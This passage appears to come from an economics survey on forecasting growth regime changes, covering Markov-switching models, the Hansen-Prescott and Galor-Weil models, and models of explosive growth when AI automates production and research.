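The model updates the probability of a recession as each output figure arrives. Suppose the data so far give a 90 percent chance that the economy was expanding last quarter, and output then falls at an annual rate of 2 percent. On the estimates in the middle column, the chance of a recession this quarter, before taking the new figure into account, was 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.74, or 15 percent. With noise of 3.3 percentage points, a fall of that size is about 6.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, which raises the chance to 52 percent. A second such quarter raises it to 83 percent. Hamilton reports that probabilities calculated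 this way, from the figures available at the time and with a one-quarter delay, have followed the official recession dates closely.

The two regimes are less robust than this record suggests. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, re-estimated the original model on revised data for the same years. He found Hamilton's solution and two others that fitted better, in which the low regime was a severe slump lasting little more than a quarter. When he extended the data to 1986, he no longer found Hamilton's solution. A version with three regimes (recession, normal growth and rapid growth) held up better. The later estimates in the table, which come from a simpler model and a longer series, resemble Hamilton's. Still, the United States had ten recessions between 1947 and 2004, and if the number of regimes is this hard to establish for recessions,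 it will be harder for growth regimes.

### The odds of a switch that has not happened

A researcher can estimate the features peculiar to a regime only from observations within it. Hamilton's survey counts about 50 quarters of postwar recession, enough to estimate one or two parameters well. There are no observations of a frontier economy growing at 30 percent a year in peacetime. Every forecast from the two-regime model is a weighted average of growth rates already in the sample, so with the middle column's estimates, no forecast can exceed 4.6 percent a year at any horizon.

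Some versions can generate regimes that nobody has seen. In the statistician Siddhartha Chib's version, as the survey describes it, each break can bring new parameters drawn at random from around the old ones. Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann extended it so that the size and spacing of past breaks determine the odds of future ones. A forecaster can use this to assign some probability to 30 percent growth, but that probability is extrapolated from much smaller breaks.

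If the chance of a switch, q, is the same every year, the length of the present regime limits how large q can be. The probability of 150 years without a switch is (1 − q)^150, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 2 percent. A higher q would make such a long run even less likely, so 2 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At that limit, the chance of a switch within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 percent.

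The record is also compatible with a chance of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of q as equally likely, gives a probability of about 6 percent that a change will occur in the next ten years. The 150 steady years neither rule out a change within a decade nor support an 18 percent chance of one.

Even a modest chance of switching moves the mean forecast far from the median. The table below shows output relative to today's when q is 2 percent and a switch permanently raises growth from 2 to 30 percent a year.

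| Years ahead | Chance of a switch by then | Median growth | Mean growth | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 7% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 33% | 2% | 11% | 1.5 times | 17 times |
| 30 | 45% | 2% | 15% | 1.8 times | 230 times |
| 40 | 55% | 30% | 18% | 9.5 times | 3,100 times |

The median forecast stays at 2 percent for 34 years and then jumps to 30 percent in the 35th, when it becomes more likely than not that the switch has happened. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore report growth of 2 percent and 15 percent for the same year, because one gives the median and the other the mean.

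Mean output depends heavily on growth in the new regime, and the old regime provides no evidence about that growth. If a switch led to growth of 10 percent a year instead of 30, mean output after 30 years would be 4.6 times today's instead of 230 times. With growth of 30 percent after a switch, even a yearly chance of switching of one in a thousand would put mean output at 14 times today's.

In Hamilton's model, as Boldin notes, the odds that a regime will end do not change as it ages. This assumption is doubtful. If faster growth requires machines that can do most human work, there was no chance of it in 1900, and a century without a switch is little guide to the odds once such machines exist. The 150 years also begin after the last big change, so the choice of starting date helps produce the unbroken run. Longer history suggests that the yearly chance has risen, since in Hanson's sequence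 hunting was the dominant mode for about two million years and farming for less than seven thousand.

Statisticians can let the chance of switching regimes depend on something measurable, such as the price of computing. But Hamilton, writing about recessions and financial crises, warns that there are often too few transitions to estimate such a link accurately. Changes of growth regime are rarer still, with only two or three in all of history, so the link has to come from theory.

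### A technology that waits until it pays

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the industrial revolution without any sudden change in technology, tastes or policy. Their economy has two ways of making the same good. Family farms need land, while factories need only capital and labour. With the shares they chose, the two production functions are

farms: Y = A_F K^0.1 L^0.6 T^0.3

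factories: Y = A_S K^0.4 L^0.6

where K is capital, L is labour, T is a fixed amount of land, and A_F and A_S are the productivity of each method. Both A_F and A_S rise at constant rates throughout.

At first, factories are too unproductive to be worth building. Farming slowly improves, but population grows just fast enough to keep income per person constant, as in Kremer's model. A factory becomes profitable only when

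A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6,

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side is what it would cost a factory with productivity of 1 to make one unit of output. In the farming economy w and r stay constant, so the right-hand side does too. Since A_S keeps rising, it must eventually pass this threshold, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable.

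Hansen and Prescott's figures imply that factory productivity grows about 1.2 percent a year. If it starts at a tenth of the break-even level, factories stay idle for about 193 years. This productivity growth eventually causes the industrial revolution, but it does not show up in output data while factories are idle, so a break test run in year 190 would find a single stagnant regime. Once factories start up, capital and labour move into them, and after three generations of 35 years each in the simulation, less than 1 percent of resources remain in farming. Over the same period, growth in output per worker rises towards 2 percent a year.

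The model matches several facts besides the rise in growth. English real wages were about the same in 1264 as in the second half of the eighteenth century. They were more than 50 percent above normal in the century after 1410, when plague had left the population about a third below its trend. In the model, land loses importance as factories replace farms. The value of American farmland did fall, from 88 percent of GDP in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

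Hansen and Prescott took the productivity growth of factories from data on rich countries after the Second World War. An economist in 1750 could have written down the same equations, but would not have known the number that determines when the economy crosses the threshold and how fast it grows afterwards. The model also assumes, without explaining why, that factory technology improved at the modern rate for centuries before anyone used it. The farming era was less uniform than the model assumes. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero found long spells of rising income in several countries before 1800, though later declines largely cancelled out most of them.

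Trammell and Korinek apply the same logic to robots, which firms would not build until wages had risen enough to make them worthwhile. Policy could change the timing here too. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions may explain why the industrial revolution began in England rather than in China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been larger.

### Population, education and a tipping point

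Unified growth theory tries to explain why technology speeds up and why families eventually have fewer children, both of which Hansen and Prescott take as given. Oded Galor and David Weil set out the best-known version in *Population, Technology and Growth* (2000). In their model, as in Kremer's, a larger population produces more ideas. Galor and Weil add the decisions of parents, who divide their time and income between having more children and educating each one.

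While technology changes slowly, schooling brings little benefit, because children can do the work their parents did. Parents therefore spend any extra income on larger families. Population grows, which gradually speeds up technological progress. Faster progress makes old skills obsolete sooner and makes the ability to learn new ones more valuable. Once progress is fast enough, parents begin to pay for education, and educated children improve technology faster still, so the next generation has even more reason to educate its own. Parents who pay for education also have fewer children, so population growth rises and later falls, as Kremer's fuller model allows.

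A toy version shows how a small change can tip such an economy into a new regime. Suppose that population alone produces technological progress of P percent per period, and each unit of education adds 2 percentage points. Parents provide one unit of education for every percentage point by which progress exceeds 1 percent, up to a maximum of one unit. If P is 0.99, parents provide no education and progress stays at 0.99 percent. If P is 1.01, they provide a little, and progress in successive periods is 1.01, 1.03, 1.07, 1.15, 1.31, 1.63, 2.27 and 3.01 percent. A 2 percent rise in P has tripled the rate of progress. If P then slipped back to 0.99, progress would fall only to 2.99 percent, because it would still be fast enough for parents to provide the full unit of education.

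In Galor's later work, this process produces three regimes in developed countries: Malthusian stagnation until about 1750, a post-Malthusian period in which income and population both grew until about 1870, and sustained growth since then. Nielsen (2016), in *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data*, argues that none of these regimes existed. If GDP grows hyperbolically, 1 divided by GDP falls along a straight line. Nielsen plotted this reciprocal for several regions using Angus Maddison's figures and found no downward bend where growth was supposed to have taken off.

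This is weak evidence against the theory. Malthusian stagnation concerns income per person, and in Kremer's simple model total output accelerates even while income per person stays constant. Nielsen argues that income per person rose smoothly too, but that argument relies on Maddison's early figures, which Garfinkel showed rest largely on guesses. A smooth curve through sparse estimates cannot rule out a change in what was driving growth, and the estimates don't confirm Galor's dates either.

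### The Lucas critique

The change in family size illustrates a wider problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. An equation fitted to past data reflects how people behaved under the conditions and expectations of the time. If a new policy or technology changes those conditions, people behave differently and the equation stops working. Lucas was writing about governments that used such equations to predict the effects of new policies, but his argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies equally to a change of growth regime.

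Hansen and Prescott's population figures show how large an extrapolation error can be. As living standards doubled from their Malthusian level, population growth per 35-year generation rose from about 11 percent to 100 percent. A demographer who extended that trend in a straight line to living standards 18 times the Malthusian level would predict that population multiplies sixteenfold every generation, or grows 8 percent a year. In the calibration, which follows what happened as countries grew rich, population stops growing at that level. The extrapolation fails because the trend reflects how parents responded to income when education was of little use, and their response changed as education became more useful.

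Several relations in the debate over AI are open to the same objection. Estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1, but they are based on the machines firms have used so far. They cannot settle whether AI will change the elasticity, which is the point in dispute. The saving rate could also change. Trammell and Korinek point out that a higher return on capital may raise or lower it, and that automation may shift income towards people who save more.

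A break at a fixed date also makes expectations hard to model. Hamilton notes that the modeller must assume either that people knew of the break years ahead or that they were sure nothing would ever change. But people who think faster growth is possible may save, borrow or train differently before it begins. A switching model can allow for this by having people in the model assign a probability to a change.

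Economists answer the critique with structural models, which are built on features that should stay the same when the regime changes, such as people's tastes and the available methods of production. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the economy moves from stagnation to growth with all of these parameters unchanged. This approach protects a forecast only if the features the economist treats as fixed do stay fixed. For example, a model of saving could describe every incentive correctly and still forecast badly if people came to care less about the future.

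### Forecasting a regime nobody has observed

A forecaster can use statistical models to estimate how often growth has changed regime and how soon a new change would become visible. If the chance of switching is assumed constant, these models also give an upper bound on the probability of a switch. They cannot provide the growth rate of a regime that has never occurred, but structural models can if the economist assumes how productive the new technology will be. Structural models also identify variables to watch before output changes. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the variable is the cost of the unused technology relative to the one in use, and in Galor and Weil's it is the return to education.

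Structural models rarely yield a date or a probability. Trammell and Korinek set out the conditions under which AI would end the industrial growth regime but decline to say how likely those conditions are. Many forecasters therefore use scenarios, in which they assume a path for the technology, such as the share of tasks that machines can do each year, and work out what would happen to output, wages and interest rates. Epoch AI's estimates of how much automation explosive growth would require are conditional in this way.

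Scenarios make it easier to see why two forecasts differ, because their assumptions are explicit. But a reader who wants a single expected growth rate must still assign each scenario a probability, and historical data cannot determine the right one. The expected rate depends mostly on the probability assigned to the fastest scenario. If growth is 30 percent in one scenario and 2 percent in all the others, raising the probability of the fast scenario from 5 to 10 percent raises expected growth from 3.4 to 4.8 percent.

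## Growth when machines replace labour in production

The simplest assumption in a structural model of AI is that machines can do all the work that people do. In lecture slides from 2026, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck of the Malthusian age and labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age. With advanced AI, firms could produce labour the way they produce other capital. The latest revision of Trammell and Korinek works out what follows when this happens in the production of goods and services, leaving automated research aside.

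### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth today

Take an economy roughly like that of the United States. It saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and grows 2 percent a year because technology keeps making workers more productive. Its capital is worth about 2.9 years of output. A third of income goes to the owners of capital, so 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent.

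Suppose technology stops improving but people keep saving. With a fixed workforce, each new machine adds less output than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to the capital stock. Growth ends when capital equals four years of output, because replacing the 5 percent of capital that wears out each year then takes all of the 20 percent of output that people save. By then capital has risen by 66 percent and output by only 18 percent.

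### Machines that can do every job

If machines can replace workers completely, output becomes

Y = AK + BL,

where A is what a unit of capital produces in a year and B is what a worker produces. Workers no longer limit what machines can add. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out, capital changes by sY − δK each year. Dividing by K gives

growth of capital = sA − δ + sBL/K.

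The last term shrinks towards zero as capital outgrows the workforce, which leaves sA − δ. Output then grows at that rate, even without new technology or more workers.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. In its calibration, A is 0.5, δ is 10 percent and the saving rate settles at 56 percent, which gives a growth rate of 18 percent a year. An economy that starts the year with 100 machines produces output worth 50 machines. It uses 28 machines' worth of that output to build new machines, loses 10 old ones to wear and ends the year with 118.

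Growth depends on the saving rate as well as on the machines. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the same economy would build 10 machines a year and lose 10, so growth would tend to zero. People in the model save 56 percent because capital earns a net return of 40 percent a year, but nobody knows how real households would respond to such a return. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses annual growth of 18 percent as a benchmark for full automation, not as an empirical estimate. He calculates that with a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the same growth would require each unit of capital to produce 0.92 units of output a year instead of 0.5.

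Growth accelerates if A rises. At the last saving and depreciation rates above, growth is 7.5 percent a year when A is 0.5. If A improves by 2 percent a year, it doubles every 35 years, so growth reaches 20 percent after 35 years and 45 percent after 70. This is the path described in the opening section, where output grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Firms would also have more reason to raise A than today, because the supply of workers would no longer limit what better machines could produce. Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving could prevent the acceleration only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

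### When robots become worth building

Robots need not improve for this regime to begin. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base partly on work by Hanson, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them:

Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α).

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, α is the share of income that equipment earns, and A now raises the productivity of all inputs. A unit of capital turned into robots does the work of θ workers, so replacing one worker takes 1/θ units of capital.

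A firm builds its first robot when the wage it saves exceeds what the same capital would earn as equipment. With competition, the wage is (1 − α)Y/L and a unit of equipment earns αY/K. Robots therefore pay when θ(1 − α)Y/L is greater than αY/K, or

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

Capital per worker rises as the economy grows, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold, much as idle factories eventually became profitable in Hansen and Prescott's model.

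Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. With α at one third, a robot that could do everything an average worker does, and that lasted as long as other capital, would be worth building if it cost less than about $850,000. If its cost stayed at $5 million, it would become profitable after about 90 years of 2 percent annual growth in capital per worker.

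Crossing the threshold changes how the economy grows, because a shortage of labour no longer limits what extra capital can produce, but output does not jump at that point. Suppose the price of robots stays fixed, other technology improves at the pace that used to produce 2 percent growth, the saving rate is 20 percent and depreciation is 5 percent. Growth is then 2 percent at the crossing, 2.9 percent fifty years later and 5.7 percent after a century, while the labour share falls from 67 percent to 40 percent and then 10 percent. Gradual wage growth can therefore end the industrial regime, but growth speeds up within a few years only if robots become far cheaper than the break-even price.

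The next table shows how much cheaper, for the same economy with no further technical progress.

| Price of a robot that replaces one worker | Yearly return on capital, before wear | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | 12% | none |
| $200,000 | 31% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 49% | 5% |
| $50,000 | 77% | 10% |
| $15,000 | 172% | 29% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own model gives a similar result. With a saving rate of 20 percent, growth passes 30 percent a year once an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that computing hardware equivalent to one human brain already cost about that much. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost is ten times higher and people would have to save their entire income. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so this obstacle may not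 last. The estimate also leaves out the robot's body. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a threshold of $10,000 for a general-purpose robot.

### Land, energy and other fixed factors

Machines also need land, minerals and energy, which firms cannot always produce more of. Trammell and Korinek add such a factor by writing output as

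Y = A × F(K, L)^c × W^(1−c),

where W is the fixed factor, for instance land, and c is the share of income that goes to capital and labour together. Once machines have replaced workers, c is simply the capital share. If the saving rate is steady, capital grows as fast as output in the long run. Output growth g therefore equals technology growth plus c times g, which gives

g = technology growth / (1 − capital share).

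The same formula describes today's economy, where labour is the main factor that saving cannot increase. With a capital share of 33 percent, each point of technology growth produces 1.5 points of output growth. If automation raises the capital share to 95 percent and leaves 5 percent for natural resources, each point produces 20 points of output growth. Growth of 2 percent a year would then become about 27 percent, roughly 13 times as fast. If resources instead received 10 percent of income, growth would be about 13 percent a year, and if they received 20 percent, about 7 percent.

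Growth tends towards this rate, but the approach can be slow. With a capital share of 95 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, once growth is close to this rate, the remaining gap halves only about every 44 years. Cheap robots would shorten the transition by immediately raising the return on capital.

Trammell and Korinek think hard resource limits are unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. A boom could therefore last a long time, but not forever. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year with no gain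 in energy efficiency, its energy use would equal all of that sunlight in little more than 30 years.

The small cost share is weaker evidence than the physical margins. The formula assumes that the resource share stays at 5 percent however scarce resources become, which requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the supply of energy does not grow. A tenfold increase in all other inputs then multiplies output by 6.9, and energy's share of income rises from 5 to 34 percent. A hundredfold increase multiplies output by only 17, compared with 79 under the formula. Trammell and Korinek note that studies often find elasticities well below 1 over short periods and higher ones over long periods. A boom lasting a few years is therefore more exposed to an energy shortage than one lasting decades.

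Chips and power stations differ from land because firms can build more of them. Korinek and Suh expect chips, and the factories that make them, to be bottlenecks in the short term. In their model, scarce computing power earns very high returns, and all new investment goes into it until its returns fall to those on other capital. Recent supply growth fits this account. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, a growth rate of 130 percent a year. But spending on information-processing equipment is still under 2 percent of American GDP. A small industry can grow that fast by drawing workers, electricity and materials from the rest of the economy, which is not possible for the economy as a whole.

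For an economy that doubles every few years, construction time could matter more than the total supply of resources. If machines start work years after firms pay for them, each year's new machines are funded from the smaller output of an earlier year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, a two-year delay would cut growth from 18 percent to 12, and a five-year delay would cut it to about 8. With the same depreciation, an economy that would otherwise grow 30 percent a year would grow only 12 percent with a five-year delay. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly in their model. They also point to China's catch-up growth, which reached 15 percent in single years, as evidence that a country can expand its capital quickly. The simple calculation above shows a larger effect, and large power stations and chip factories commonly take several years to build.

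### Wages and the labour share

The labour share falls in almost every version of this economy, but wages may rise or fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that more AI capital lowers the labour share if and only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, σ, is above 1. In the paper's baseline, where σ is 2, 10 percent more AI capital lowers the labour share by about 1 percent of its value.

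Wages can rise while labour's share of output falls, provided output grows enough. When σ is 2 and only capital improves, wages rise with the square root of output, so a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold while the labour share falls to a tenth of its former level. With perfect substitution, more machines leave wages unchanged. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has caught up. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those who compete most directly with the immigrants may lose.

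Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that workers use. Trammell and Korinek give an example with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which workers use equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector until returns in the two sectors are equal. If equipment earns a third of income in the workers' sector, wages rise only if workers' productivity improves more than half as fast as the robots'. A fixed factor such as land lowers wages further, because machines and people compete for it. If machines substitute perfectly for people and technology improves only the machines, wages fall towards zero.

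The one exception to the falling labour share occurs if machines can build more machines without workers, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and workers, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly 1. If capital earns a third of the income from consumer goods and the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows 10 percent a year and the labour share in that sector stays at two thirds. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on the elasticity being exactly 1.

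Korinek and Suh model how wages change as machines take over tasks that differ in how much computation they require. People can do every task, while machines can do only those that require less computation than a threshold, which rises over time. As long as capital is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do, workers are scarce and automation can raise their wages. Once the automated fraction of tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, the tasks that only people can do are too few to employ everyone. People then compete with machines, and a worker's wage equals the return on a unit of capital. With the model's starting values and no further investment, this happens when 82 percent of tasks are automated.

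| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | grows about 2% a year | rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | growth rises to 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | the same acceleration, sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, with a long tail left | rapid early growth | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

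The last scenario shows that the result depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. When some tasks always remain for people, wages in this calibration grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, if machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages collapse if that share exceeds 18 percent. Adding a fixed factor with a 10 percent share of income reverses even the business-as-usual result. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

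In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the wage falls from 1.40, the level implied by their starting values, to 0.50, a drop of 64 percent. Trammell and Korinek agree that wages would probably rise at first, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average wages while lowering the labour share. But Trammell and Korinek object that today's data cannot determine the wage after full automation. The data measure how much labour contributes alongside capital but do not separate the importance of human tasks from workers' productivity in them. Different splits between the two fit today's data equally well but give different wages once machines can do everything. With the elasticity that Korinek and Suh use, doubling both the weight on labour and workers' productivity leaves today's figures unchanged but makes the final wage four times as high, which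 would turn the fall into a rise.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about the level of wages. In his model, AGI can do any job given enough computing power, and a worker's wage settles at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Output grows with the supply of computing power, so the labour share tends to zero. Total wages still stay above their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before.

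This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Restrepo's workers start with no computing power and need no other scarce resource, so they can recreate the old economy on their own. A worker without machines in Korinek and Suh's model would produce 0.50, which equals the wage after full automation. The earlier wage of 1.40 depended on capital that earns more elsewhere once automation is complete. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when production needs other finite resources, because the workers' separate economy would have to compete for them. He also finds that wages adjust smoothly if computing power limits automation, but can drop suddenly if the limit is the discovery of new algorithms.

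### The premises in dispute

The case for fast growth from automated production holds only if machines can replace people in essentially all work, investment in them stays profitable, and construction keeps pace with demand.

The most disputed premise is that machines can fully replace human labour. According to 80,000 Hours, most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that sufficiently autonomous robot workers will not be possible. Trammell and Korinek find little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computers. This is evidence against the idea that the new regime has already begun, but weaker evidence about machines that do not yet exist. Much of the disagreement between forecasters depends on the separate question of what happens if machines can do most tasks but not all.

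If machines can fully substitute for labour, it is easier to argue that they will be profitable, because a cheap machine that can do any job earns a high return. The argument is weakest on price, since the machine may not be cheap once its body and energy supply are included. Even if it is cheap, growth depends on how much of the return its owners reinvest.

How quickly the machines could be built has received less attention, and there is little direct evidence on it. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to produce between 100 million and 1 billion human-sized robots a year. At the lower rate, there would be as many robots as American workers in less than two years. But the robots would also need chips, electricity and workplaces, and sustained growth requires the industries that supply all of these to expand together.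 Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of how much output each unit of such automated capital would produce. Economists who accept that machines could fully replace labour could therefore still reasonably disagree about whether growth would be 5 or 30 percent a year.

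## Growth when machines also do research

The growth rates in the last section depended on technology that either stayed the same or improved at a given pace. Machines that do research would determine that pace. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends largely on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

### How ideas get harder to find

In Kremer's model, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to technology, so more researchers mean permanently faster growth. Twentieth-century data contradict this. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet growth did not speed up. In 1995 Charles Jones (the Jones of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) proposed a model that fits both facts. In Ord's notation, its central equation is

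dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Diminishing returns to research, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

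growth of technology = λ × growth of researchers / β.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which the theory takes as given. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers raises the growth rate only temporarily. If λ is 1, technology ends up at 2^(1/β) times the level it would otherwise have reached.

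Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured these diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, but chips improved more than a millionfold over the same period. With β at 0.2, an 18-fold rise in research effort improves chips by a factor of 18^5, or about 1.9 million. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3.1.

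| Field | β | Technology after research effort doubles for good |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 32 times |
| AI software | about 1 | 2 times |
| The economy as a whole | 3.1 | 1.25 times |

The figure for software is the least certain of the three. In the rest of this section, β stands for Jones's β divided by λ.

### When software improves itself

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software. Let S be the efficiency of that software, meaning the amount of AI work that a given stock of computers can do. If S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L in Jones's equation with S, and holding the number of computers fixed, gives

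(dS/dt)/S = kS^(1−β),

where the left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency and k is a constant. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32 times |
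| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 9.4 times |
| 3.1 | 12, 51, 221, 945 | 3.9 times |

When β is below 1, AI researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder, and progress is hyperbolic. When β equals 1, the two effects cancel and progress is exponential. When β is above 1, progress slows even though the researchers keep improving themselves.

When β = 1, software grows at a steady rate only as long as the number of computers is fixed, because its growth rate is proportional to computing power. If companies add 30 percent more computing power every year, the growth rate of software also rises by 30 percent a year, from 50 percent to 65 and then to 85. Software then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

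Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of the AI. AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought greater returns, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Feedback between research and the wider economy

Software is only one of the technologies involved. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Better chips allow more AI researchers to run, and those researchers improve both chips and software. Higher output also pays for more computers and more research. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense that it is faster than exponential, if

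fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1.

Each f is the share of work that AI does instead of people: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research on all other technology. βS, βH and βA measure how fast ideas get harder to find in those three research sectors, and α is the share of income that goes to capital in ordinary production.

One way to derive the condition is to follow the effects of a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce, which is the number of computers multiplied by the efficiency of their hardware and software. The extra AI workers raise total input to software research by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent more efficient. In the same way, they make hardware fH/βH percent more efficient.

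Other technology improves by fA/βA percent. Output rises by 1/(1−α) times as much, as the last section showed, because a richer economy also builds more capital. AI workers in ordinary production add another fY percent to output once the capital stock has caught up. If spending on computers rises in line with output, the number of computers grows by the sum of these two gains in output.

Adding everything up gives the percentage by which the AI workforce grows as a result of the original 1 percent. If the total is above 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

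Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. With α at one third, some combinations are:

| Work that AI does | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All production, no research | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| All research outside computing, nothing else | 0.48 | not explosive |
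| 13.4% of work in all four sectors | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.32 | explosive |

The first row describes the economy from the last section, in which machines do every job and growth settles at a constant rate. More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that AI could take over all research in medicine, materials science and every other field outside computing without making growth explosive, because ideas in the economy as a whole get harder to find so quickly. Hardware matters most because its β is so low. Automating one more percentage point of chip research adds as much to the total as automating five more points of software research.

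The 13 percent threshold depends on that value for chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note marked as rough, reports that experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. If chips became as hard to improve as software (βH = 1), the threshold for uniform automation would rise from 13 to 29 percent.

### The six-year path to a singularity

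The condition determines whether growth will eventually explode, but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity (the date at which the equations give infinity) within six years.

The simulation assumes this automation, so estimating the date of the explosion requires a separate forecast of when AI will be able to do all software research. It also assumes that measured rates of diminishing returns will hold at levels of technology far beyond those in the data.

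Delays are a further problem for the six-year figure. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If every new AI system takes at least three months to train, progress may be extraordinarily fast, but it never becomes infinite. The chip part of the loop is slower still, because a better design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips. This matters for the simulated case, where software alone brings the total to 1 and chip research supplies 0.25 of the remaining 0.32. A realistic delay in making chips would probably postpone the explosion by years, but growth would still speed up.

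### How uncertain the returns to software research are

Researchers estimate βS by comparing how much software has improved with how much research went into it. Forethought collects several estimates, most of them by Epoch AI, of how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The reciprocal of that number is β.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Implied β |
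|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| AI software, plausible range | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |

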